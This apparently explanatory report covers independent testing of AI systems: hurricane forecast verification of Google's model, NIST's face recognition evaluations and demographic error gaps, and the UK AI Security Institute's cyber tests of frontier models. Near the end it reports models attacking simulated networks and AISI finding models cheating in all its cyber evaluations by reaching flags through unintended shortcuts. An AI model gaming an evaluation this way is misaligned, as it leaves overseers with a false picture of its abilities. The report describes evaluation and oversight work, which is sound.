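Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed a month later. It made a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the European Centre's single best forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, according to *GraphCast* (2022). Each target is one quantity at one altitude, forecast a set time ahead, such as humidity five kilometres up in three days. The next step was to compete with the European Centre's ensemble, which is more useful to anyone who has to plan for bad outcomes. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet reported in *GenCast* (2023) that their model beat the ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

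These percentages show how often a model won but not by how much, and many of the targets overlap, since a model that predicts temperature well at one altitude will usually do so at the next one up. The developers also ran the tests themselves and had to choose what to count as the true weather. They scored GenCast against ERA5 and the European ensemble against the European Centre's own real-time estimates. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced FGN, describes this difference. The choice is defensible because each model started from one of those datasets and would have shown errors from the first hour if scored against the other. But ERA5, which GenCast started from in these tests, is not available to forecasters in real time. For FGN, the Google team ran both of its models on data that a forecaster would have had on the day.

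The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran Huawei's model itself in 2023 instead of waiting for better tests from the companies. It started the model from its own real-time estimates of the atmosphere and published the resulting charts online beside its own.

### Google's model at the Hurricane Center

The Hurricane Center and Google work together under a research agreement. According to NOAA, Google supplies forecasts in near real time and runs Weather Lab, a website that displays them. NOAA supplies data and its own models' output, regularly evaluates new versions of Google's model, and gives the company its findings. Both share the results with the public. Google's engineers had built the hurricane model with help from scientists at the Hurricane Center and Colorado State University.

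The Hurricane Center first used AI models of this kind in its daily work during the 2025 season. Every six hours, its forecasters predict each storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. At the end of the season, staff compare each forecast with the best track, their final reconstruction of the storm. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

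*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average errors for the official forecast and for the mean of Google's ensemble. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.15 miles each) and intensity errors are in knots.

| 2025 season | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
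| Atlantic track, Google | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track, Google | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic intensity, Google | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
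| Eastern Pacific intensity, Google | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

The table covers only times when all the main models had a forecast available, so that no model's score improves because it lacks a forecast for a difficult storm. This excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific storms, which came before Google's model was available. Over the whole Atlantic season, the official two-day forecasts had an error of 53.4 nautical miles for track, slightly above the government's target of 52, and 13.7 knots for intensity, against a target of 10.

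Google's lead over the official forecast in the Atlantic, which Cangialosi and colleagues call slight, looks larger when measured by error in miles than by skill. They define skill as 100 × (*b* − *f*) / *b*, where *f* is the forecast's error and *b* is the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved. The baseline's error at two days was large, at 191 nautical miles, so the skill scores were close, with 74 percent for the official forecast and 78 percent for Google's. Google's error was 16 percent smaller than the official forecast's at two days and 18 percent smaller at three. The official forecast improved on its previous five-year average by 9 percent at two days. In the Pacific, Google's error was 27 percent smaller than the official forecast's at four days.

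The five-day figures are less reliable because they come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. Google's narrow loss in the Atlantic is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

The official intensity forecasts were about as accurate as Google's in the Atlantic and more accurate in the Pacific. The government's main physics-based model, the Global Forecast System, did badly on longer Atlantic track forecasts. Its five-day error was 362 nautical miles, the largest of the main models and more than twice that of the official forecast or Google's.

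National Hurricane Center forecasters could see Google's output before they wrote their own forecasts, so the two sets of forecasts were not independent. They used it in forecasting Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 160 knots and killed 93 people across the Caribbean. While Melissa was still a disorganised tropical storm, the Center noted that all 50 members of Google's ensemble showed it becoming a major hurricane, and the Center predicted rapid strengthening to Category 4. In a later forecast, the Center set its intensity closest to Google's ensemble mean, which it described as one of that year's best guides to intensity.

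According to Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors through four days than those of every model, including the one the forecasters had relied on. The official forecasts also gave Jamaica nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Google's track forecast was as good as the official one or slightly better.

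By 2026 this had become routine. For Iselle, a Pacific storm in August, the National Hurricane Center placed its forecast track very close to both Google's and that of HCCA, a weighted blend of models that corrects each one for its past errors. A day or so later it moved its track towards the equator, closest to Google's. The forecasters compare Google's output with several other models, depart from it when they see cause, and publish their reasons each time, so they are not simply passing it on.

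The official scores for 2026 will not come out until spring, but James Franklin, a former head of the Hurricane Center's forecasting branch, keeps a preliminary count. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, Google's track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were smaller than the official ones, by as much as 30 percent at five days. Google's intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were better than both. Most of the evidence must come from the Pacific, because NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic.

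That hurricane was Isaias, which came ashore at Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Physics-based models had first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while Google's forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a private weather company, that scored whole ensembles. Its measure takes the average distance of the members from the real storm and subtracts half their average distance from each other, so a tight cluster in the wrong place scores badly. Google's models scored best, followed by the European and American public AI ensembles. The physics-based ensembles scored worst and forecast landfall a day or more too late. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) adds that the Hurricane Center's blended forecast predicted Isaias's strength better than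 Google's did.

Forecasters change the official track gradually, even though they could lower their average error by copying Google's model, which now predicts tracks better than the official forecast. A model's predicted track can shift sharply every six hours, and officials cannot cancel and reorder an evacuation each time it does. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

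The Hurricane Center has not always been so frank about its position. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, written after the 2025 season, Hogsett said that the official forecast surpassed "any individual model forecast". The Center's own figures show that this was not true of track forecasts. Hogsett led the Center's adoption of AI models, then left and founded HurriLab in June 2026. Departures like his can deprive a public body of much of its knowledge about a new technology.

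### Rare extremes and other weak points

A model can have a low average error and still make a mistake that matters. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) describes how Google's model had the smallest overall error during Erin in August 2025 but missed the timing of the storm's turn out to sea. The distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions does not show whether the forecast got the path or the timing wrong. For people deciding when to leave, a 50-mile error along the path is quite different from a 50-mile error to one side of it.

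AI models predict a hurricane's track better than its intensity, partly because of their training data. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a ring that can be narrower than the spacing of ERA5's grid, so ERA5 understates the intensity of violent storms, and models trained on it do too. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model beat the official track forecast in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. So far the correction works only on the single forecast, and professional forecasters rely more on the ensemble. Google's additional training on cyclone records probably explains much of its advantage on intensity.

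Rare events are a deeper problem because a model that learns from examples may have few or none to learn from. In 2025, researchers led by Y. Qiang Sun at the University of Chicago tested this with FourCastNet, an AI model from the chip maker Nvidia. They removed every hurricane of Category 3 or stronger from its training data, then gave it the early stages of Category 5 storms. Its everyday forecasts were as good as before, but it could not predict that the storms would become so strong. When the researchers removed strong hurricanes from only one ocean, the model kept some skill there, so it had learned something from storms elsewhere. This is fairly reassuring about storms that would be new to Florida but have already occurred in the Philippines, and much less reassuring about weather with no precedent anywhere, which a warmer climate will produce more often.

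Human forecasters still outperform models at predicting rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. This can make a weak storm dangerous overnight. The Hurricane Center scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of times rapid intensification was forecast, occurred, or both, so false alarms and misses count equally. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that the official forecast scored higher than every model available in real time, including Google's. The forecasters said AI ensembles and better regional models had given them the confidence to make bolder predictions.

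Nobody can yet explain well why an AI model gets a particular storm right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes forecasters uncomfortable. Michael Lowry, a former adviser to the Hurricane Center, said that developers also update AI models every few months or even weeks, while physics-based models change at most once a year. By the time a public body has scored a model over a full season, the firm may have replaced it.

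### Public AI models

Weather services have responded by building their own AI models. The European Centre was quickest, putting its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System into daily use in February 2025 and adding an ensemble that July. The Centre trained the model on ERA5 and then on its more recent real-time estimates. It still runs its physics-based model, which it needs to produce the starting estimates for both models. The Centre also publishes the AI model's code and trained parameters, so outsiders can run it and look for faults, which they can't do with a model that a firm keeps private.

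NOAA launched its own AI weather models in December 2025, including an ensemble and a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. Its developers started with Google's GraphCast, a private model with public parameters that had been trained on a European public archive, and trained it further on NOAA's estimates of the atmosphere. NOAA said that a 16-day AI forecast used 0.3 percent of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent, but that the first version was worse at predicting how strong tropical cyclones would become. A year later, NOAA's AI ensemble had predicted the track of Isaias much more accurately than its physics-based ensemble.

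The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on a model called FastNet, which was also trained on ERA5. The Met Office wants to run AI and physics-based models side by side. Its physics-based model runs on a supercomputer that Microsoft operates, so even a service that builds its own models can depend on a company for computing power.

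None of these public models has matched Google's on hurricanes. They are still worth having, because a government would still be able to run a good forecast if Google raised its price or lost interest. Staff who have trained a model themselves will also ask better questions about somebody else's. NOAA, though, got part of that expertise from the model it borrowed.

### Who checks the private models

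Forecast verification, which scores forecasts against the weather that then occurred, is the main check on these models. A firm can tune its model to do well on archived weather from 2018, but each day provides a new test whose answers neither Google nor the National Hurricane Center can know in advance. The Hurricane Center also publishes its individual forecast errors back to 1970, so outsiders such as Franklin can do their own calculations.

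The Hurricane Center has a conflict of interest, because it competes with the models it scores and its staff decide afterwards where the storm actually was. This record, called the best track, is partly a matter of judgement. Staff smooth out short wobbles in a storm's path, which can shift a position by five to ten miles or more. That is smaller than the average track errors three days out, which run from 45 to 81 nautical miles. The Center has also published tables in which its own forecasts lose. The smoothing matters more for 12-hour forecasts, where the official and private errors differ by less than a mile.

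Scoring live forecasts is slow, however, and a single season may include few of the events that matter. If a firm has released its model's parameters, public scientists can evaluate the model faster by running it on past weather. *Accelerating Community-wide Evaluation of AI Models For Global Weather Prediction* (Radford, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a free archive of such runs for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a version of FourCastNet. It holds two ten-day forecasts a day from October 2020 onwards. The team ran each model from both the American and the European estimate of the atmosphere, so researchers can work out how much of an error comes from the model and how much from its starting point. The team's website also shows live forecasts from these models beside physics-based ones.

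Google's hurricane model is not in this archive, and the Hurricane Center relies on the company to send the model's forecasts. In 2025 the Center found that forecasts from some AI models did not arrive reliably or on time. When that happens, forecasters can at least use other models.

Hurricane scores are of limited use to a wind farm or an insurer. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a federally funded laboratory in Colorado, is developing a testbed for such users called BEACON (Benchmark Evaluations for AI and Conventional NWP, or numerical weather prediction). NSF NCAR's *BEACON* describes side-by-side tests of AI and established physics-based models, using measures suited to a particular decision. The testbed runs on METplus, a set of scoring tools that weather centres around the world already use, so another laboratory could repeat the calculations. One of its first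 published comparisons is between Huawei's model and a version of GraphCast.

In *BEACON AI Testbed*, NSF NCAR offers to be a "trusted referee" for sponsors who want to know whether a model is ready to use. NCAR has the expertise, but it also develops its own AI weather models and would be judging their competitors. Sponsors may also want to keep unflattering results private. The Hurricane Center publishes every season's scores, good or bad, and BEACON would be a stronger check on private models if NCAR did the same.

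## NIST's tests of commercial face recognition

NIST, the US measurement agency, has been testing other people's face recognition software since about 2000. It has no product in the market, so it avoids the conflict of interest that the National Hurricane Center has when it scores private forecasts while issuing its own. The vendors' trade body, the Security Industry Association (2020), called the programme the "most respected evaluator" of the technology in the world. NIST has since renamed it from the Face Recognition Vendor Test to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

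### How NIST runs a test

Face recognition software turns two photographs into strings of numbers and compares them to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A passport gate makes one such comparison, while a police search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes how NIST tests commercial face recognition. A vendor sends NIST its software as a compiled library, which hides how the method works. NIST runs the library on its own machines against photographs the vendor has never seen, and publishes the error rates under the vendor's name. Taking part is free, apart from the cost of adapting the software to NIST's interface.

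NIST keeps the photographs secret so that nobody can train software on them. They are mugshots, visa pictures and border-crossing images that US agencies took in their ordinary work. The Department of Homeland Security, which uses face recognition at airports, supplied some of them (NIST, 2021). A university would struggle to collect millions of labelled photographs like these, and a vendor that did so would not be a neutral judge. In the continuous test of one-to-one comparison, vendors may submit new software only once every four months, which also makes it harder to tune a product to the secret photographs by trial and error.

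Because the data are secret, outsiders also cannot check them for mistakes. NIST (2021) itself found and disclosed that its mugshot collection had included tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Removing these images lowered every vendor's miss rate.

### Two kinds of error

The software scores how similar two photographs are and accepts them as the same person if the score is at or above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects.

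Suppose a tester has five pairs of photographs of the same person, which the software scores 95, 91, 84, 77 and 62 for similarity, and five pairs of different people, which it scores 66, 48, 35, 20 and 12. With a threshold of 60, the software accepts all five same-person pairs but also accepts the different-person pair that scored 66. The false non-match rate is 0 and the false match rate is 20 percent. With a threshold of 70, the software rejects that pair but also rejects the same-person pair that scored 62, so the two rates swap. No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because one different-person pair scored higher than one same-person pair.

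A vendor could therefore advertise a very low rate for either error by letting the other rise. NIST prevents this by setting each product's threshold to give the same false match rate, often one in a million, and then comparing how many genuine pairs each product misses.

Searching a database is harder because every person in it adds another chance of a false match. If the software compares a photograph with *N* people separately, and each comparison has a false match rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* is one in a million, that chance is about 1 percent for a database of 10,000 people and 63 percent for a database of a million. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some search software works differently and does not follow this formula, so NIST tests searching separately.

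### The 2018 study of accuracy

In 2018 Grother and colleagues tested 127 algorithms, nearly all from companies, mainly on 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. To measure progress, they also rebuilt the photograph set from NIST's 2013 test and repeated it exactly, searching for people in a database of 1.6 million. The table gives the share of searches in which each year's best algorithm missed the right person.

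| What counted as a miss | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person below a threshold that limits false alarms to 1 search in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The best software made about 20 times fewer misses when a person would be checking its list of candidates, but only six times fewer when it had to avoid false alarms by itself. At least 28 developers had overtaken the best product of 2013, yet in some tests the weakest algorithms still missed more than half the people they should have found.

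Vendors had made these gains by switching to deep neural networks, which were transforming all of image recognition at the time. Grother and colleagues believe that NIST's regular tests helped the field progress, but the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of the new technique. It did give buyers good independent evidence that software from 2013 was obsolete.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

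NIST already held the vendors' software, so it could also test whether error rates differed between groups of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so for the other photographs the team used country of birth as a rough substitute, choosing 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

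The team applied one threshold to everybody, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies had instead compared groups at the same false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false matches. The team's main finding was this difference in false match rates, which often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

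In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False matches were also two to five times as common in women as in men. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters, although NIST did not investigate causes.

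The Security Industry Association objected to how people had interpreted the study, and stressed that the most accurate products showed "undetectable" differences between groups. This was true of some software for searching databases, including products from Idemia and NEC, but most algorithms showed differences. Grother and colleagues declined to average across vendors, because a customer normally uses one algorithm, and instead published more than 1,200 pages of charts. This was right for buyers, who could look up a particular product, but it let everyone else quote whichever result they liked.

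### Results in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy has kept improving. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best system in NIST's March 2026 results missed one genuine pair of mugshots in 500, with false matches at one in a million. When the same system compared visa photographs with pictures from an airport-style kiosk, it missed about one in 30.

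In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) argued that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed if the database contains a reasonably recent photograph of the person and both images are of decent quality. In one demonstration, software matched a 2014 photograph of Grother in full profile to a 2004 portrait stored among those of 12 million other people. Twins, children and photographs that are many years old still cause problems.

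The demographic gaps remain large. In March 2025 the top-ranked system had 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Such narrow groups provide less data, and taking a ratio amplifies the noise. The average for the ten best systems is more reliable, at about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. Wrong names on some countries' visa photographs could inflate NIST's figures, but Klare has a commercial interest and his company's data is not public.

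Some of the gap can also come from who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an algorithm that raised about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as European women, which gave each search more chances to raise a false alarm, but this accounts for only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

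### Why vendors take part

No law requires companies to submit their software, and some don't, but more than 350 algorithms were in the one-to-one test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Companies take part mainly because customers read the results. In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, the vendor TECH5 said that buyers of large identity systems, such as those for passports and elections, use NIST's results as a reference when choosing a product. TECH5 was discussing the fingerprint test, but face recognition companies act as if this were also true of their customers. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release in August about its top results in the latest search test. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*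 reported even a product's climb from 289th to 178th place.

NIST has gained influence without any power to approve or ban a product, because a vendor that stays out of its tests has to explain its absence to customers who can see its competitors' scores. NIST says that its tests are neither certification nor purchasing advice.

But vendors work hardest on whatever improves their ranking. NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, but Grother and colleagues admitted in 2019 that the prime incentive was still to reduce misses overall. They planned to report results in a way that would push vendors towards equal false match rates, and NIST now publishes side by side the groups on which each algorithm performs worst and best. The Federation of American Scientists found that, among leading vendors that had submitted several versions since 2018, some had reduced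 their demographic gaps, while others had not improved or had become worse. Publishing demographic figures has been a weaker incentive than publishing overall accuracy was, probably because few buyers use them to choose a product.

### What the rankings leave out

Critics have long complained that NIST's photographs are of unrealistically high quality. Most are posed portraits, whereas a shop camera may catch a blurred face from above. NIST replied in 2019 that it had found large differences in false matches between demographic groups even in high-quality images, and that its border photographs were taken under less controlled conditions. This is a fair defence of the demographic study, but the 2026 kiosk result shows that accuracy falls quickly as image quality drops, and surveillance images are usually worse than kiosk images.

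The software that NIST tests may also differ from the software a customer is running. Vendors send prototypes from their research laboratories, and a police force may have bought its system years ago. In an example from Grother's talk, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly matched two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Grother and colleagues advised buyers in 2018 to check whether their software was older than the versions in the tables, and in 2019 to test their own system on their own images.

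A good score also does not make a particular use acceptable. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after software proposed him as a match for a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. He was innocent but spent 17 months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. Police often set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a list of candidates, even if the culprit is not in the database. The false alarm rate is then 100 percent by design, and the outcome depends on what officers do with the list, which NIST does not test. NIST also cannot settle how large a difference between groups is tolerable. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified this for any use of biometrics.

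### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began applying the same approach to general AI models. NIST's (2026) road map for the AI Technology Evaluation describes a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Many public benchmarks and their answers are on the internet, and developers train models on much of it, so a model may score highly partly because it has memorised the answers.

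Outside organisations supply a task they care about and the data for it, and learn how leading models perform. Model developers learn how they compare with their rivals. NIST scores every model by the same measure and will publish a leaderboard with each model's name and the uncertainty of its score. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks, which involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The Information Technology Laboratory runs both this programme and the face tests. CAISI is a separate part of NIST.

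The programme is still tiny. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST will accept very few more in the first of four phases. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, some using sensitive government data. None of the first three tests covers the dangers that AI institutes were set up to study, such as help with hacking or biological weapons.

Much of NIST's face recognition method should carry over to testing other AI models. NIST can keep test data secret, treat every developer alike, publish poor scores as well as good ones, and repeat an old test years later. It has less of an advantage in data. Border agencies produced millions of labelled photographs as a by-product of their work, but no agency has a comparable store of tasks for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, so experts have to write them.

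Scores for general models are also harder to interpret. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and face recognition software returns a single number for the pair. A general model's result depends on its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it gets, as the testers of o1 found when they had to repair its use of software tools. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft that would help organisations design their own tests instead of relying on a standard one, much as Grother and colleagues had advised users of face recognition.

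The largest difference is who runs the software, although people in both fields call their testing "black-box". NIST runs face recognition products on its own computers, using copies that the vendors cannot alter during the test, and the photographs never leave those computers. In 2018 the slowest products needed about a second on one ordinary processor core to turn a photograph into numbers, so NIST could run them all. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, and its parameters are among its developer's most valuable secrets, so testers usually send their questions to the developer's servers. The developer could then record the questions, change the model, or end the access. Withheld data would stay secret only as long as the developer kept its promise not to look at it or train on it.

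In the road map, NIST invites developers to "submit" models but does not say whether it must hold a copy of them. NIST can download an open-weight model and test it as it tests face recognition software. To test a closed model, it would need either the parameters and enough computing power to run them, or a contract that protects the test data on the developer's machines.

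## How the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models

Unlike NIST in its face recognition tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually has to test closed models on the developer's servers. It has tried to make up for this by hiring people who know AI laboratories from the inside and by writing its own tests.

### Money and staff

AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, puts the government's total backing at £360 million. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion. It can't run a closed model on them unless the developer hands over the parameters, so they probably help most with open-weight models and AISI's own research.

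The institute says it has a "unique structure" inside government that lets it operate like a startup, but its pay is still limited. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and The Star reports that many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. A hundred people on the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's budget. The limit is therefore probably due more to public pay rules than to a lack of money, and a larger budget alone would not remove it. In October 2026 AISI still reported "over 100" technical staff, the same figure as in June, though it said it was growing quickly.

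Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Christopher Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who ran OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI. Others came from the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The current directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

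Some staff told The Star they saw the job as a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. There seems to be no public count of how many have gone to companies whose models they tested. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, so AISI kept some of her knowledge and she did not take it to a laboratory.

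In the best-documented move to a laboratory, Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that reviews jobs taken by former ministers listed his official dealings with the industry as a risk in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. It noted that he had been the driving force behind the Bletchley Park summit and accountable for many decisions that affected AI companies.

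Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and were discussing a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026, so he gave up a great deal of money. Selling shares resolves a financial conflict of interest, but it doesn't help when a tester hopes to work for OpenAI in two years. That kind of conflict is harder to see and probably more common.

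### How the hacking tests work

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, with two main kinds of test.

The first is a set of 96 narrow tasks, most of them "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. They cover skills such as breaking codes, attacking websites, and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten).

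AISI also estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It plots the model's success rate against these times, fits a curve, and finds the task length at which the model has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, which is called the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks, and less often on longer ones. AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about a sixfold increase each year.

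A time horizon is easier to explain to a minister than a score on a list of puzzles, and it has no maximum. But it relies on estimates of human working time, and some tasks that take people a long time are tedious rather than difficult.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model attacks from a foothold inside it. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The range records how far each attempt gets, so testers also learn from failed attempts.

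### From Claude Mythos to Zero Energy

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. AISI published its test results six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Because it got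 stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent (a 95 percent Wilson interval). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Chance could quite easily produce that gap between two equally good models. The newer version's three successes in ten attempts at Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

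In AISI's April tests, nobody was defending the ranges, the ranges lacked some common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from each other.

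The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The builders of the earlier ranges had planted a weak path for the model to find. In Zero Energy, the builders followed good defensive practice and planted no such path, so the model had to find a way in that they had missed.

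Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model never succeeded. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
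|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is much stronger evidence than three in ten, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would rarely succeed all twelve times.

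AISI ran both models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The results support OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. AISI built the range itself and the models could have failed, so its findings are a separate check on the company's claim.

De Zoete wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once a model solves a range on every run, the range can show only whether later models are faster or cost less. The institute had spent five months on a test that measured the limits of GPT-5.6 Sol but gave only a lower bound for its two successors. If models keep improving at this rate, AISI will have to build each range for models that don't yet exist.

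The scores can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut the testers didn't intend gets credit for a skill it may not have, so someone has to read the record of what it did. AISI has written software to help with this, because a single run can now produce far more text than a person could comfortably read.

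### What a small computing budget hides

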